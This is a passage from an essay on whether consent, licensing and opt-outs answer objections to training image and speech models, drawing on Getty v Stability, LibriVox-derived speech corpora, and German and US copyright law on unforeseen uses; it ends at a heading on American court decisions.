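# Consent, Licensing and Opt-Outs in Image and Speech Model Training: Which Objections Survive

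## How photographs and recordings became training data

Image generators produce pictures from written descriptions, and speech synthesisers read text aloud in a human-sounding voice. Developers build both by running huge numbers of existing pictures or recordings through a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. Photographers, illustrators, narrators and private people made most of those pictures and recordings for other purposes, often years before such programs existed. Many of them now object, and developers have responded with licences, opt-outs and schemes for asking consent. Whether these responses are good enough depends partly on what happens to a picture or recording before and during training, and on who already had a stake in it.

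### From a web page to a model

University researchers in Munich and the company Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. It is unusually well documented because the picture agency Getty Images sued over it. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that any of it took place in the United Kingdom. The English High Court still described the training in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), largely from facts that both sides accepted.

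LAION, a German non-profit, built the LAION-5B dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It searched the archive for images with "alt text", the hidden description that a web page attaches to a picture, and used another model to filter the pairs of image and text. The dataset is a list of 5.85 billion links with captions and contains no pictures. Anyone who wants to train on it must first download the images from the links, a step called materialisation. Stability stored its copies on Amazon's servers and made further temporary copies in the memory of the processors that did the training. The various versions of its model were trained on subsets of LAION-5B totalling about 3 billion pairs, and Stability admitted that one of these subsets includes some 12.3 million items from Getty's websites.

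An encoder then compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, z. The training program mixes in random noise, ε, to get a noisy version, a·z + b·ε, where a and b set how much of the picture remains. The network uses the noisy version and the caption to compute an estimate of the noise, ε̂. The program measures the error, in the standard form ‖ε − ε̂‖², and works out what small change to each weight (an adjustable number in the network) would reduce it. It combines these changes over a batch of pictures, applies them, and moves on to the next batch. A single picture therefore changes the weights only a little, and patterns shared by many pictures shift them consistently.

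After training, the program no longer needs the pictures. A user types a description, and the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an image matching the description remains. The weights of the first public versions fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, while the LAION-5B pictures take up roughly 220 terabytes. Part of the copyright claim depends on whether such a file can still contain copies of some of the pictures.

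A speech synthesiser learns from recordings paired with their text. Audiobooks work well because the text already exists, and many researchers have used volunteers' readings from the LibriVox project. For other recordings, a speech recogniser supplies the transcript. Software aligns the words with the sound and cuts the recording into clips of a few seconds. It then commonly turns each clip into a spectrogram, a grid that records the loudness of each frequency band about every hundredth of a second. With 80 bands, an eight-second clip becomes more than 50,000 numbers. The network computes a spectrogram from the text, and the training program compares it with the spectrogram of the real reading and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. A second network turns spectrograms into audible sound. Many newer systems replace the spectrogram with a sequence of sound codes and predict each code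 from those before it, but they too learn by comparison with the actual recording.

Developers who train a speech model on many speakers usually give it a voiceprint for each clip, which is a numerical description of the speaker's voice. The model learns to separate what is said from who is saying it. This lets some systems imitate a person from a few seconds of speech, even if that person was never in the training data.

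In training both image and speech models, the maker's work serves as the correct output. The program adjusts the network to bring its output closer to each photograph or recorded reading, though the effect of any one item disappears among millions of others.

### Maker, rights holder, recorded person

One of the sample works in the Getty trial is a stock photograph that Devon Stephens took in April 2007. That November he uploaded it to iStock, a stock-photo site that Getty owns, under an exclusive agreement. He kept the copyright but gave the agency the power to license the picture, so customers deal with the agency as the rights holder. He also uploaded model releases, the forms in which the people in a photograph (the recorded persons) permit the use of their likeness. A release gives them no share in the copyright. Stability did not contest that the sample works went into version 1.4 of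 its model and several later ones. The court found that the company knew, or had reason to believe, that its training data had been scraped without the copyright owners' consent.

The maker of a picture can hold even fewer rights than Stephens did. Rentz, a Getty staff photographer, took another of the sample works, a 2018 portrait of the film director Christopher Nolan. Under English law, an employer owns the copyright in an employee's work from the outset unless the two agree otherwise, and the High Court of Justice found that Getty owned the copyright in the portrait. A developer who wanted a copyright licence would have gone to Getty, and neither Rentz nor Nolan would have had to be told.

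In speech recordings, the maker and the recorded person are usually the same. When a publisher hires an actor to read a biography, for example, the actor both makes the reading and is the person recorded. The publisher will typically own the recording, while the biographer may own the copyright in the words, so there may be two rights holders. If the producer splices in a minute of an old radio interview with the biography's subject, the file also holds the voice of someone who neither made the audiobook nor owns any part of it. The roles of maker, recorded person and rights holder then belong to different parties, as with the Nolan portrait. Without the interview, the narrator can object both as a worker whose reading a developer used and as a person whose voice a machine can now copy. In photography, those two complaints usually belong to different people.

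### Provenance

Provenance is the record of where an item of training data came from, who made it and on what terms the collector obtained it. Without that record, a developer cannot tell whom to ask for permission. Professional archives also have gaps in their records. In the same trial, Getty failed to prove that it owned two photographs of storm clouds over the Gabba cricket ground, which its photographer Mark Kolbe took in 2015. According to a company letter, an Australian subsidiary had employed Kolbe from 1998, but that subsidiary did not exist until 2006, and the only contract in evidence was with a different Getty company.

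The web dataset LAION-5B came with minimal rights metadata, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, and its source, Common Crawl, does not filter for copyright status or personal information. A link identifies the site that hosted a picture, but not the photographer or the terms of use. Some of this information can appear in the picture itself, as on Getty's sites, where still photographs carry a watermark with the photographer's name. *How Do Data Owners Say No* (2025) reports a search for copyright notices in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion web images with text. The search covered the images, the accompanying text and the metadata embedded in the image files. It found signs of a notice in 1.22 million English samples in a smaller portion of the collection, which the paper scales up to about 122 million in the whole. The three sets of results hardly overlapped,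 so a developer who checks only the captions will miss most of the notices. A picture without a notice is not free to use either, since copyright in a photograph does not depend on one.

The most systematic work on provenance comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine-learning researchers and lawyers. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the group's first audit, traced 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections, all of them for fine-tuning, the stage at which developers adapt an existing language model. Annotators gathered every licence statement they could find on hosting sites and in papers, and looked for one that the dataset's creators had applied to the data, not just to the accompanying code. Where several applied, they classed the dataset by the strictest. More than 70 percent of the datasets had no stated licence on GitHub and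 Hugging Face, where researchers share such material. The annotators reduced that share to 30 percent, which suggests that most of the missing licences existed but were lost as people repackaged the data. Of the Hugging Face licences they checked, 66 percent were in a different category of use from the one the creators had chosen, often a more permissive one.

These figures describe the licences attached to datasets. Mahari and colleagues relied on what dataset creators reported about their own licences, and note that most creators seem to assume they own what they compiled. A dataset can carry the licence its compiler intended and still consist of photographs the compiler had no right to license.

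A later audit by the initiative, from December 2024, comes closer to that problem. It covered nearly 4,000 public datasets of text, speech and video. Since 2019, web crawls, synthetic data and social media platforms, especially YouTube, have been the largest sources of such data. The audit also traced datasets back to their source material. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, yet more than 80 percent of the source content in widely used datasets was barred from commercial use. The first figure is a share of datasets and the second a share of content, so the gap between them is not a rate of mislabelling. Still, a developer who reads only a dataset's own licence will often miss a condition attached to its source material.

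Neither audit covers still images, and the figures for sound have since grown. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026) documents a corpus of speech and other sounds for training models that match audio with descriptions. Its 316 academic datasets supply about 84 million samples, while a single entry for YouTube data supplies 1.18 billion. In its catalogue, 69 percent of sources declare a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence that lets others reuse a work on set conditions. About a third of those declarations rule out commercial use or altered versions. Because the 69 percent is a share of sources, the YouTube entry counts no more than a dataset of a few thousand clips, so the figure is a poor guide to the terms on which most of the audio entered the corpus.

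Outsiders cannot audit the training data of many commercial systems. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) tabulates music generators by their training data, and 43 of the table's 105 rows list only data that was undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. It also cautions that good documentation of a source does not establish that its creators agreed or were paid, which is true of speech and images too.

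### The objections, the remedies and the test

People who made, own or appear in this material object on eight grounds.

- Unforeseen use: makers published their work before generative models existed and so never agreed to this use of it.
- Unlicensed copying: developers copied protected works without the permission of whoever owned them.
- Wrong licensor: the party that sold or gave permission had no right to give it for training.
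- Defective consent: the maker did say yes, but without understanding the use or without a real chance to refuse.
- Use of a face or voice: the person in a picture or recording has a claim that neither the maker nor the rights holder can sign away.
- No way back: someone who withdraws permission after training cannot get the work out of the weights.
- Competition and pay: developers sell a substitute for the work of the very people whose work trained it, and pay them little or nothing.
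- Harm to a community: the damage falls on a group, such as the speakers of a small language, and permission from individual members does not cover it.

Developers and legislators have offered three main remedies. One is a licence, which is a rights holder's permission to use a work on stated terms. Getty, for example, trained the image generator it launched in 2023 on a library that it holds under licence. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) argues that a licence counts only if it covers the operation in question, so permission to print a photograph in a magazine does not settle whether anyone may train a model on it.

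Under an opt-out rule, use is lawful unless the rights holder has objected in the required form. The European Union's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, works this way for most users. The exception came up in a German photographer's lawsuit against LAION.

Consent is a person's informed and free agreement to a particular use. It differs from a licence in who gives it and what that person must know. Getty could license the Nolan portrait for training without telling Rentz or Nolan, and the licence would still be valid.

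The test for each objection and remedy is whether the objection would still be sound if the remedy were carried out fully and honestly. An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, so the test is whether the remedy makes any premise false. Suppose Stability had bought a licence from Getty for the Nolan portrait, at a fair price, with a clause that named the training of image generators. The complaint of unlicensed copying would no longer be sound, because its main premise would be false. The licence would not affect the premises of a complaint from Nolan that the model can produce his face, because he was not a party to the deal. If that complaint was sound before the licence, it survives licensing, though a different remedy, such as asking Nolan, might still resolve it.

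The test is generous to developers because it assumes they are diligent, and few have been. It separates complaints about how someone carried out a remedy from complaints that the remedy could never resolve. An objection that fails the test may still be strong in practice. A developer cannot license a picture without knowing who owns it, and the records for most pictures in a web-scale dataset do not identify the owner.

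## The objection that makers never foresaw AI use

Many makers released their work on terms that do not mention AI training, and they object that such permission should not cover it. VoiceProductions, a Belgian voice agency, and BELVA, the Belgian voice artists' union, raised this objection about LibriVox, a volunteer project that has published free audiobooks since 2005. In The Auto Channel's *VoiceProductions and BELVA Push for Regulation to Protect Voice Rights* (2025), they argued that nobody had mentioned AI when the volunteers signed up, so none of them had agreed to have their voices used in commercial systems. The agency has a stake in the outcome because it sells the work of professional voice actors, but many makers with nothing to sell have raised the same objection.

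The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Permission reaches only the uses that the maker could have had in mind when giving it.
2. Makers who released their work before generative models existed could not have had model training in mind.
3. So their permission does not reach model training.

LibriVox is a hard case for the objection because its volunteers gave about the widest permission a maker can give. If the objection holds for them, it will hold for most other makers too, but even if it fails for them, it may still hold for someone who signed a narrower agreement.

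### What the volunteers agreed to

LibriVox volunteers read aloud books whose copyright has expired in the United States and release the recordings into the public domain. In *Librivox*, a December 2006 Creative Commons interview, founder Hugh McGuire said the books were free for anyone to use and the group did not want to add restrictions of its own. Some volunteers disliked the idea of companies using their readings without credit, and the group debated this several times. McGuire said most volunteers saw the files as "our little gift to the universe".

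LibriVox's *Copyright and Public Domain*, a page of its volunteer wiki, warns new volunteers that other people may sell their recordings, remix them and leave out the reader's name. It gives some deliberately far-fetched examples, such as a reading of Darwin playing in the background of a pornographic film, and adds, "You really have to let go!" None of the examples involves a synthetic voice. Still, VoiceProductions and BELVA were wrong to describe the volunteers' agreement as one for educational and non-profit use. LibriVox's *August 2007 Template*, a text for people translating the website, already stated that anyone could sell the recordings.

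Anyone who used the public domain dedication written by Creative Commons, a licensing non-profit, acknowledged that others could exploit the work for any purpose, "including by methods that have not yet been invented or conceived".

### From audiobooks to speech corpora

Speech researchers began using the recordings within two years. *Automatic Building of Synthetic Voices from Large Multi-Paragraph Speech Databases* (Prahallad, Toth and Black, 2007) showed how to turn a LibriVox audiobook into a synthetic voice with little manual work. At the time, most developers built voices from sentences read separately, and the results lacked expression. An audiobook keeps the rhythm of a story, but a chapter can run for over an hour, too long for an ordinary computer to match with its text at once. Their program took thirty seconds of sound at a time, matched it with the next 125 words of the book,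 cut the recording at the first pause and started again from there.

The three Carnegie Mellon University researchers used 308 minutes of a woman reading *Emma* and 369 minutes of a man reading *Walden*. One criterion for choosing readers was whether they were irritating to listen to. The researchers noted that speech synthesis was not LibriVox's purpose. They wrote that the works were in the public domain in the United States, so "we are not restricted in how we use them", though copyright might limit their use elsewhere.

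Larger collections followed, including LibriSpeech, which Panayotov, Chen, Povey and Khudanpur released in 2015 for training speech recognisers. OpenSLR's download page, *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*, lists a separate file with some of the readers' spoken LibriVox announcements and gives the corpus a licence that requires credit. Users must therefore credit the corpus but not the volunteers who did the reading.

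Keith Ito released LJ Speech in July 2017, according to *The LJ Speech Dataset* (2017). He cut all 13,100 clips from passages of seven non-fiction books that Linda Johnson recorded for LibriVox in 2016 and 2017. A synthesiser trained only on these clips speaks in her voice. The dataset's page lists Johnson as co-author in its suggested citation but includes no statement about consent. It ends with a request to use the data "for good and not evil", which has no legal force.

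By 2019 many researchers were using LibriSpeech for speech synthesis, although its compilers had designed it for recognition. In *LibriTTS*, Zen, Dang and colleagues (2019) at Google adapted it for synthesis. LibriSpeech's sound quality was too low, and its text lacked the punctuation that helps a synthesiser learn where to pause. They went back to the original LibriVox files and discarded noisy clips and sentences where the reading did not match the book, keeping about 60 percent as much audio as LibriSpeech. On a five-point scale of naturalness, listeners rated the resulting synthetic speech above 4 for five of six voices, while real recordings of the same readers scored between 4.46 and 4.65. The researchers thanked the "thousands of Project Gutenberg and LibriVox volunteers".

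*Libri-Light* (Kahn, Rivière and colleagues, 2019) introduced a far larger collection, again for speech recognition. Microsoft researchers then used it to train VALL-E, a synthesiser that can imitate a stranger's voice from a three-second recording (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*). *Libriheavy* (2023) added the matching text to Libri-Light, and *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes a successor trained on the result and claims "human parity" for it in the subtitle.

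| Corpus | Year | Hours | Readers | Original purpose | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 2015 | 982 | 2,484 | Recognition | Zen and colleagues |
| LJ Speech | 2017 | 24 | 1 | Synthesis | *The LJ Speech Dataset* |
| LibriTTS | 2019 | 586 | 2,456 | Synthesis | Zen and colleagues |
| Libri-Light | 2019 | over 60,000 | over 7,000 | Recognition | Wang and colleagues |
| Libriheavy | 2023 | 50,794 | 6,736 | Recognition | *Libriheavy* |

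Adding up the hours in these datasets would count some recordings twice, because LibriTTS reuses the readings in LibriSpeech and Libriheavy reuses those in Libri-Light. VoiceProductions and BELVA estimated that AI companies were using 30,000 to 40,000 hours of LibriVox recordings, well below the number of hours in Libri-Light alone.

### Could the volunteers have foreseen it?

People who wanted to train computers on speech approached LibriVox early. In October 2006 a visitor to VoxForge, a project that collected speech for open-source recognition software, suggested LibriVox as a source (*Librivox data*, 2006). In May 2007 a VoxForge organiser wrote to McGuire, who told him to raise it with the volunteers. A day later the LibriVox website linked to VoxForge. LibriVox's *How to Send Your Recording* invites volunteers to send their uncompressed files and the text to "our friends at VoxForge".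 In August 2007 the same organiser passed on news of Interslice, a Carnegie Mellon tool for building synthetic voices from LibriVox and similar recordings (kmaclean, *Automatic Segmentation of LibriVox Audio*, 2007).

A volunteer who followed these discussions in the summer of 2007 could have known that people were training computers on the recordings, and that some of those computers would produce speech. Computer-read books were also familiar by then. McGuire had said in the 2006 interview that he did not like them. Taken literally, the claim that makers could not have had model training in mind is false for most of LibriVox's history. Johnson's readings date from about ten years after the link to VoxForge.

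An objector can answer that the volunteers foresaw much more limited uses. In 2007 a researcher could make a passable artificial voice from five hours of one person's reading. Nobody expected a system that trains on 7,000 people and then copies another person's voice from a three-second sample. Whether the use was foreseeable therefore depends on how specifically one describes it. Volunteers could have foreseen that computers would be trained on speech, but probably not that someone would sell audiobooks in a copied voice.

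Whether the objection holds depends on which differences between the expected and actual uses would have mattered to the volunteer's decision. Someone happy to help a dictation program might refuse to help a program that replaces human readers. If so, the objection rests on the volunteer's reasons as well as on what they could foresee, and those reasons vary between volunteers.

The premise is much stronger for pictures than for speech. Illustrators who put drawings online in 2010 and photographers who shared their work on Flickr under open licences had nothing like the VoxForge link to go by. Researchers were already training programs to recognise objects in photographs, but programs that could make usable pictures from a typed description were more than a decade away.

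### What volunteers said about it

LibriVox volunteers disagreed about synthetic voices made from their readings. In the forum thread *Synthetic voices from Librivox recordings*, one wrote that knowing "on an intellectual level what public domain means" was different from facing the practical results. Andy Minter said he read for enjoyment, as he might take part in a sport, and would be pleased if other people found a way of "turning an honest penny from it". Another volunteer suspected that some readers thought the public domain was a rule about old books and did not expect anyone to alter or sell their own recordings. The thread is undated, but that last comment refers to the 1923 cut-off for American books, which applied until the end of 2018, so the volunteers were reacting to synthetic voices from before the current generation.

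A longer discussion took place in April 2023. Fry, in *ChatGPT, and GPT-4, and AI in our futures*, did not object to the recordings being in the public domain but wrote "My voice is mine", and asked whether the law protects people against copied voices and invented speeches. One member said that Google had taken every LibriVox recording up to two years earlier to generate AI voices, and that this was not wrong because the recordings were in the public domain. The member gave no evidence that Google had taken every recording, but Google did use LibriVox recordings for LibriTTS. An administrator, who signed off with "Viva LibriVox. Viva AI", thought the technology could help many disabled people.

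A few forum posts cannot establish what 7,000 readers think, but they do show that some volunteers object and others do not. The volunteer who suspected that readers had not understood the public domain was worried about the scope of the permission, while Fry was worried about imitation and would have had the same worry even if LibriVox's wiki had listed voice cloning among its examples.

### Can permission cover what nobody thought of?

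The premise that permission covers only uses the maker could have foreseen is too strict. Suppose a woman tells her grandson that he can have anything in her attic, and he finds a violin that she never knew was there. He may take it, because she gave permission under a general description that the violin fits. Similarly, someone who recorded *Emma* as an audiobook in 2005 could not have foreseen smart speakers, but nobody thinks that playing the recording on one requires fresh permission.

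If the violin turned out to be a Stradivarius, many people would say that the grandson should at least go back and ask. The grandmother's ignorance matters here because knowing would probably have changed her mind. The objection can therefore replace its first premise with a weaker one, that general permission does not cover a use that differs in kind from anything the maker could have expected, if the difference would have given the maker a serious reason to refuse. Under this premise, general permission still covers the smart speaker but may not cover the voice synthesiser.

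Defenders of the public domain have a strong reply. A public-domain dedication is meant to allow uses that nobody has thought of, and the Creative Commons wording expressly mentions them. The grandmother never considered the possibility of a Stradivarius, but the volunteer read a warning that strangers might use the recording in ways nobody could yet imagine, and released it anyway. Such gifts are useful because later users do not have to ask. In the thread *Pirated productions*, a LibriVox volunteer argued, about resale, that a duty to ask the creator would turn the public domain back into copyright. That duty would also affect people the objectors do not have in mind, such as an archivist restoring old recordings or a programmer building a reading aid for blind people.

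I think this reply succeeds for copying the recordings, at least where the volunteer read and understood the terms. SPDX's *Creative Commons Public Domain Dedication and Certification* reproduces the text of the dedication, in which the maker gives up "all present and future rights under copyright law". Copyright protects a recording but not the sound of a person's voice. The dedication therefore allows someone to copy Johnson's clips into a training set, but it does not settle whether that person may also sell a machine that speaks in Johnson's voice.

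Even for copyright, a public domain dedication is less final in American law than its wording suggests. Techdirt's *Why We Still Can't Really Put Anything In The Public Domain* explains that the law contains no clear procedure for giving up a copyright, so a dedication is closer to a promise not to enforce it. Press2ToContinue, in *Why We Still Can't Really Put Anything In the Public Domain*, adds that authors' right to end a transfer after 35 years might let them take a work back out of the public domain. For a recording from 2006, that would be in 2041.

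### Context and broad consent

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offers a way to resist the reply from the public domain without relying on foresight. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she rejects the idea that information is free for every purpose once it is public. She argues that every social setting has norms about how information should move, and she describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes. If a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence and the doctor tells the patient's employer, the recipient and the terms change, so the doctor breaks a norm even though the information is the same. Breaking a norm counts heavily against a new flow but does not rule it out, because a new practice sometimes serves the values of the setting better than the old one.

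A LibriVox recording gives listeners a novel, and they happen to hear the reader's voice. In training, a company's program receives the recording and mostly extracts how people sound. There is some evidence that LibriVox had a norm about this. In the 2018 thread *computer generated text-to-speech*, which begins with a post by Jones, a member asked whether the project accepted machine readings, and an administrator replied that it used "real people, even some that speak somewhat robotically". VoxForge also asked before it put out its appeal, and McGuire passed the question to the community.

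The evidence is thin, though. The 2018 answer concerned what LibriVox would accept, not what others might do with its files. VoxForge wanted a link on the website and better copies of the recordings, and its organiser was already planning to convert the published audiobooks in bulk. The main difficulty is that contextual integrity includes the terms on which information is shared among the things that define a norm, and LibriVox's terms explicitly allowed anyone to use the recordings for any purpose. The theory better supports people who published a recording without any such declaration, such as a family that posted a video of a child's school play. A listener might infer from the setting what that family expected, but LibriVox explicitly tells volunteers on its wiki not to rely on such expectations.

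Medical researchers have argued for decades about consent to unforeseen uses. A biobank stores blood or tissue for studies that nobody has designed yet, so it cannot describe those studies to donors. Many biobanks ask instead for broad consent, which covers a wide range of future research within certain limits. Critics such as the philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason, in *Coding and Consent* (2004), argued that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general. If correct, this argument would directly support the foreseeability objection. Defenders of broad consent answer that people can make an informed decision to leave later choices to someone else, as patients do when they let a surgeon decide during an operation.

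Defenders of broad consent attach conditions that LibriVox only partly meets. *Broad Consent for Research With Biological Samples* (2015), by Christine Grady and colleagues, reported the conclusions of a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health. The participants accepted broad consent if donors agreed at the outset, somebody reviewed later studies, and researchers kept in touch with donors where feasible. Bioethicists call consent without any limits blanket consent, and usually treat it with more suspicion. A LibriVox dedication is blanket consent. Volunteers get a clear warning at the start, but nobody reviews later uses or tells them about any.

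Volunteers who record audiobooks may need fewer safeguards than people who give blood to a biobank. Blood donors are often ill, and they trust an institution that has duties towards them. A volunteer who reads Thoreau into a microphone at home takes a smaller risk and knows that strangers will have the file. People are also entitled to make gifts without supervision. But the risk has grown since 2006, because a voice recording is now enough to imitate the speaker, which makes the comparison with tissue samples more than a metaphor. I take from the biobank debate that unspecified consent can be valid, but that it weakens as the risks grow and nobody contacts the people who gave it again.

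### How the law treats unknown uses

Courts and legislators faced the problem of unforeseen uses long before AI, when films were shown on television and books became computer files. If a narrator signed a contract with an audiobook publisher in 1995, does it allow the publisher to train a speech synthesiser on the recording, or to license the recording to a company that will?

Germany once had a rule close to the foreseeability objection. From 1966 until the end of 2007, section 31(4) of its Copyright Act voided any grant of rights for a still unknown type of use, however broad the wording. The rule protected authors, but it also kept broadcasters and publishers from putting their archives online without tracing every contributor. Section 31a replaced it in 2008. An author can now grant rights for unknown uses in writing, and can revoke the grant until three months after the other party has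 sent notice of the new use to the author's last known address. Under section 32c, the author also gets separate pay once the new use begins. Both sections make an exception for authors who give everyone a free, non-exclusive licence. These authors, whose position resembles that of a LibriVox volunteer, need no written contract and can forgo the pay.

When a contract does not list the permitted types of use individually, Section 31(5) determines how far the rights extend by the purpose both parties had in mind. This rule is a more moderate version of the objection's first premise because it does not require anyone to have imagined the particular use.

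The effect of the 1995 contract depends largely on who signed it. An illustrator who drew the cover counts as an author, so the old ban applied. A transitional rule, section 137l, later gave the publisher the missing rights if the contract had transferred all the essential rights exclusively, without limits of time or territory, and the author did not object. For a use that became known only after 2008, the author can still object within three months after the publisher sends notice, and has a right to separate pay if the use goes ahead.

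The narrator is a performer, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2002 that the old ban did not protect performers. The narrator therefore has to rely on the purpose rule, which courts also apply to performers. The purpose of an audiobook contract is to sell an audiobook, so a phrase like "all rights" would probably not cover speech synthesis. Performers have their own right to extra pay for unknown uses only under contracts made since March 2017.

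No general American statute covers this, so courts read the contract. In *Cohen v. Paramount* (1988), a song's copyright owner had licensed it in 1969 for a film to be shown in cinemas and on television. A federal appeals court in California held that the licence did not allow Paramount to sell the film on videocassette. The court relied on the licence's wording, on a clause reserving all other rights, and on the fact that home video recorders were unknown in 1969, so nobody could have bargained over them. If the 1995 contract lists cassettes, compact discs and radio and reserves everything else, the narrator would keep the training rights under *Cohen*.

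A federal appeals court in New York took a more neutral approach in *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998). In 1939 Stravinsky had given Disney a broad licence to use *The Rite of Spring* in *Fantasia*, and Disney released the film on video in 1991. The court held that if the words of a licence can reasonably cover a new use, the person who granted it has to show that the parties excluded that use, at least where it was foreseeable at the time. If the narrator's contract covered the recording "in any medium now known or later invented", the narrator would have the harder task. The publisher would still have to persuade a court that training a synthesiser is a medium for an audiobook. Foreseeability would be arguable, since engineers in 1995 were already assembling synthetic speech from recorded fragments.

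In *Random House v. Rosetta Books*, Random House held old contracts to publish novels "in book form" and tried to stop Rosetta from selling the same novels as e-books under new agreements with the authors. A New York court refused a preliminary injunction in 2001 because "book form" did not ordinarily include e-books, and the appeals court upheld that refusal in 2002. On this approach, a grant to publish a reading "as an audiobook" covers only audiobooks, and the narrator could license the same reading to an AI developer.

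In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the freelance authors had not signed over electronic rights. The Supreme Court held that newspaper and magazine publishers could not sell the authors' articles to databases that presented each one separately. Without a transfer of rights, the statute allows a publisher only to reissue the collection or a revision of it. A narrator who read one story for an anthology in 1995 without transferring any rights could likewise object if the publisher sold that reading separately for training.

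In the American cases, the audience always receives the same film, novel or article in a new format. A synthesiser's customers never hear the narrator's reading, so training departs further from the original agreement than releasing a film on video did. Under the 35-year rule, an American narrator who owned the rights could also end the 1995 grant from about 2030. However, these rules govern contracts, and a developer who can rely on a copyright exception does not need a contract.

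None of the rules now in force limits permission to uses the maker could foresee. They use narrower tests, such as the purpose of the deal or the meaning of its words, and the modern German rules also require notice and payment. This approach is also a sensible model for the moral question, but it fits a LibriVox dedication awkwardly, because a dedication has no second party whose purposes a court could consider.

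### One reader, two chapters

Suppose a volunteer, Ruth, records a chapter of *Middlemarch* for LibriVox in 2006 and another in 2026. The terms and the microphone are the same, and her voice has changed only with age. Developers train a speech model on both recordings.

For the chapter from 2026, the premise that Ruth could not have had model training in mind is plainly false, so the objection as stated at the start does not apply. Synthetic readers are common, and LibriVox's forum has discussed them for years. In May 2024 a start-up advertised there for people to record training data, in a thread Hu opened, *Voiceover Artists Recruitment, Text-to-Speech Product*. The start-up said yes when asked whether it would replicate their voices.

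Ruth may still object that foreseeing something is different from accepting it. A woman who walks home through a park where she knows people have been robbed does not consent to robbery. English judges have long held in accident cases that a worker who knows a machine is dangerous has not thereby agreed to be injured by it. A photographer who expects companies to scrape her website, but publishes her pictures there because customers need to see them, has foreseen the scraping without accepting it.

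In 2026 Ruth released the chapter for any use, knowing that training was a likely one. She could have kept it or posted it elsewhere under a licence that forbids commercial use. Someone who knows how a work is likely to be used, and releases it voluntarily when they have a real alternative, comes as close to accepting that use as people do in most agreements. If neither was a real alternative for Ruth, her complaint is that she wasn't free to refuse, and it doesn't depend on when she recorded the chapter. Contributors to Common Voice, a project that collects speech specifically for training, also can't complain that they didn't foresee training, though they may have other complaints.

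The chapter from 2006 is harder. Ruth accepted uses that nobody had yet conceived, in the plainest terms available, and that covers the copying. But she could not weigh the chance that a machine would one day speak in her voice. Her second recording is weak evidence that she approves of what happened to the first, because she might enjoy reading enough to carry on in spite of it, or never have heard of Libri-Light. The objection could also apply to the 2026 chapter if someone in 2046 finds a use for voice recordings that is as strange to her now as cloning was in 2006.

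Excluding the earlier chapter from training would do little to protect Ruth's voice. In tests by Wang and colleagues, VALL-E imitated speakers who were all absent from its training data. Anyone can take three seconds of either chapter and use a model trained on other people to imitate her. If she objects to being imitated, she needs a rule about imitation rather than one about old permissions.

If Ruth minds that nobody asked her, a developer can in principle describe the use and ask her now. If she then agrees with that use in mind, the objection's second premise no longer holds and the objection fails. A licence from somebody else would not answer the objection, because it would not involve her. An opt-out would answer it only if the notice reached her, which the German three-month rule tries to ensure by requiring a letter. A developer could start with the LibriVox forum, which some readers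 from 2006 still use. Others have left or died, and for their recordings a developer has only the original dedication to go by.

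## The copyright claim: copying without permission

Linda Johnson, whose LibriVox readings became the LJ Speech dataset, has no copyright claim against anyone who trains on them, because she gave up the copyright. Most photographers, illustrators and record companies have not given up theirs, and they object that developers copied protected works without permission from anyone entitled to give it.

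People often run two claims together here. One is about what the developer did:

1. Training a model requires copying the works in the training set.
2. Copying a protected work infringes copyright unless the rights holder permits it or the law makes an exception.
3. The rights holder did not permit it.
4. No exception applies.
5. So the developer infringed copyright by training.

The other is about the file that the developer ends up with:

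1. A machine can get close reproductions of certain protected works out of the weights.
2. An object from which a machine can reproduce a work is a copy of that work.
3. So the weights are a copy of those works, and anyone who hosts or sells them without permission infringes copyright.

The claim about training covers every protected picture in the dataset, including those that left no trace in the model, but it concerns copying done in a particular country. The claim about the weights applies wherever somebody distributes the file, but it covers only works the model has memorised, meaning it can reproduce them closely.

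Few developers deny that they copied. In the United States, where artists and companies have brought most of the lawsuits over image generators, the dispute about training is therefore mainly about the fourth premise.

### Fair use, factor by factor

American law has no specific exception for training, so developers rely on fair use, a general defence in section 107 of the Copyright Act. If a company downloads a stock photograph of a lighthouse to train an image generator, for example, the company has to prove that its copying was fair, and judges weigh four factors together to decide.

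Judges start with the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. They call a use transformative if it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. The Supreme Court read this factor strictly in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023). Andy Warhol made a portrait of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and in 2016 his foundation licensed it to a magazine publisher for $10,000. The court held that the factor favoured Goldsmith, because she also licensed her photographs of Prince to magazines. The company would argue that it copied the lighthouse photograph to find out how words and pictures go together, not to show people a lighthouse as the photographer did. The photographer would answer that customers buy both the photograph and the generator's output to put a lighthouse on a page.

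The second factor, the nature of the work, usually helps the photographer a little because the law protects creative works more strongly than factual ones, but it seldom decides a case. The third is how much of the work the company copied. It copied the whole picture, but judges accept that if the purpose requires it. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan entire books for a search index because the index needed the full text and users saw only snippets.

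The fourth factor is the effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value. Harm is easy to see if the generator produces the same lighthouse photograph for free. A lost licence fee is harder to assess. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee for that use, so if the missing fee always counted, the defence would always fail on this factor. Courts therefore count only lost fees from licensing markets that already exist or are likely to develop. Picture agencies now sell licences for training, so the photographer has a better argument than she would have had in 2018.

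### What American judges have decided

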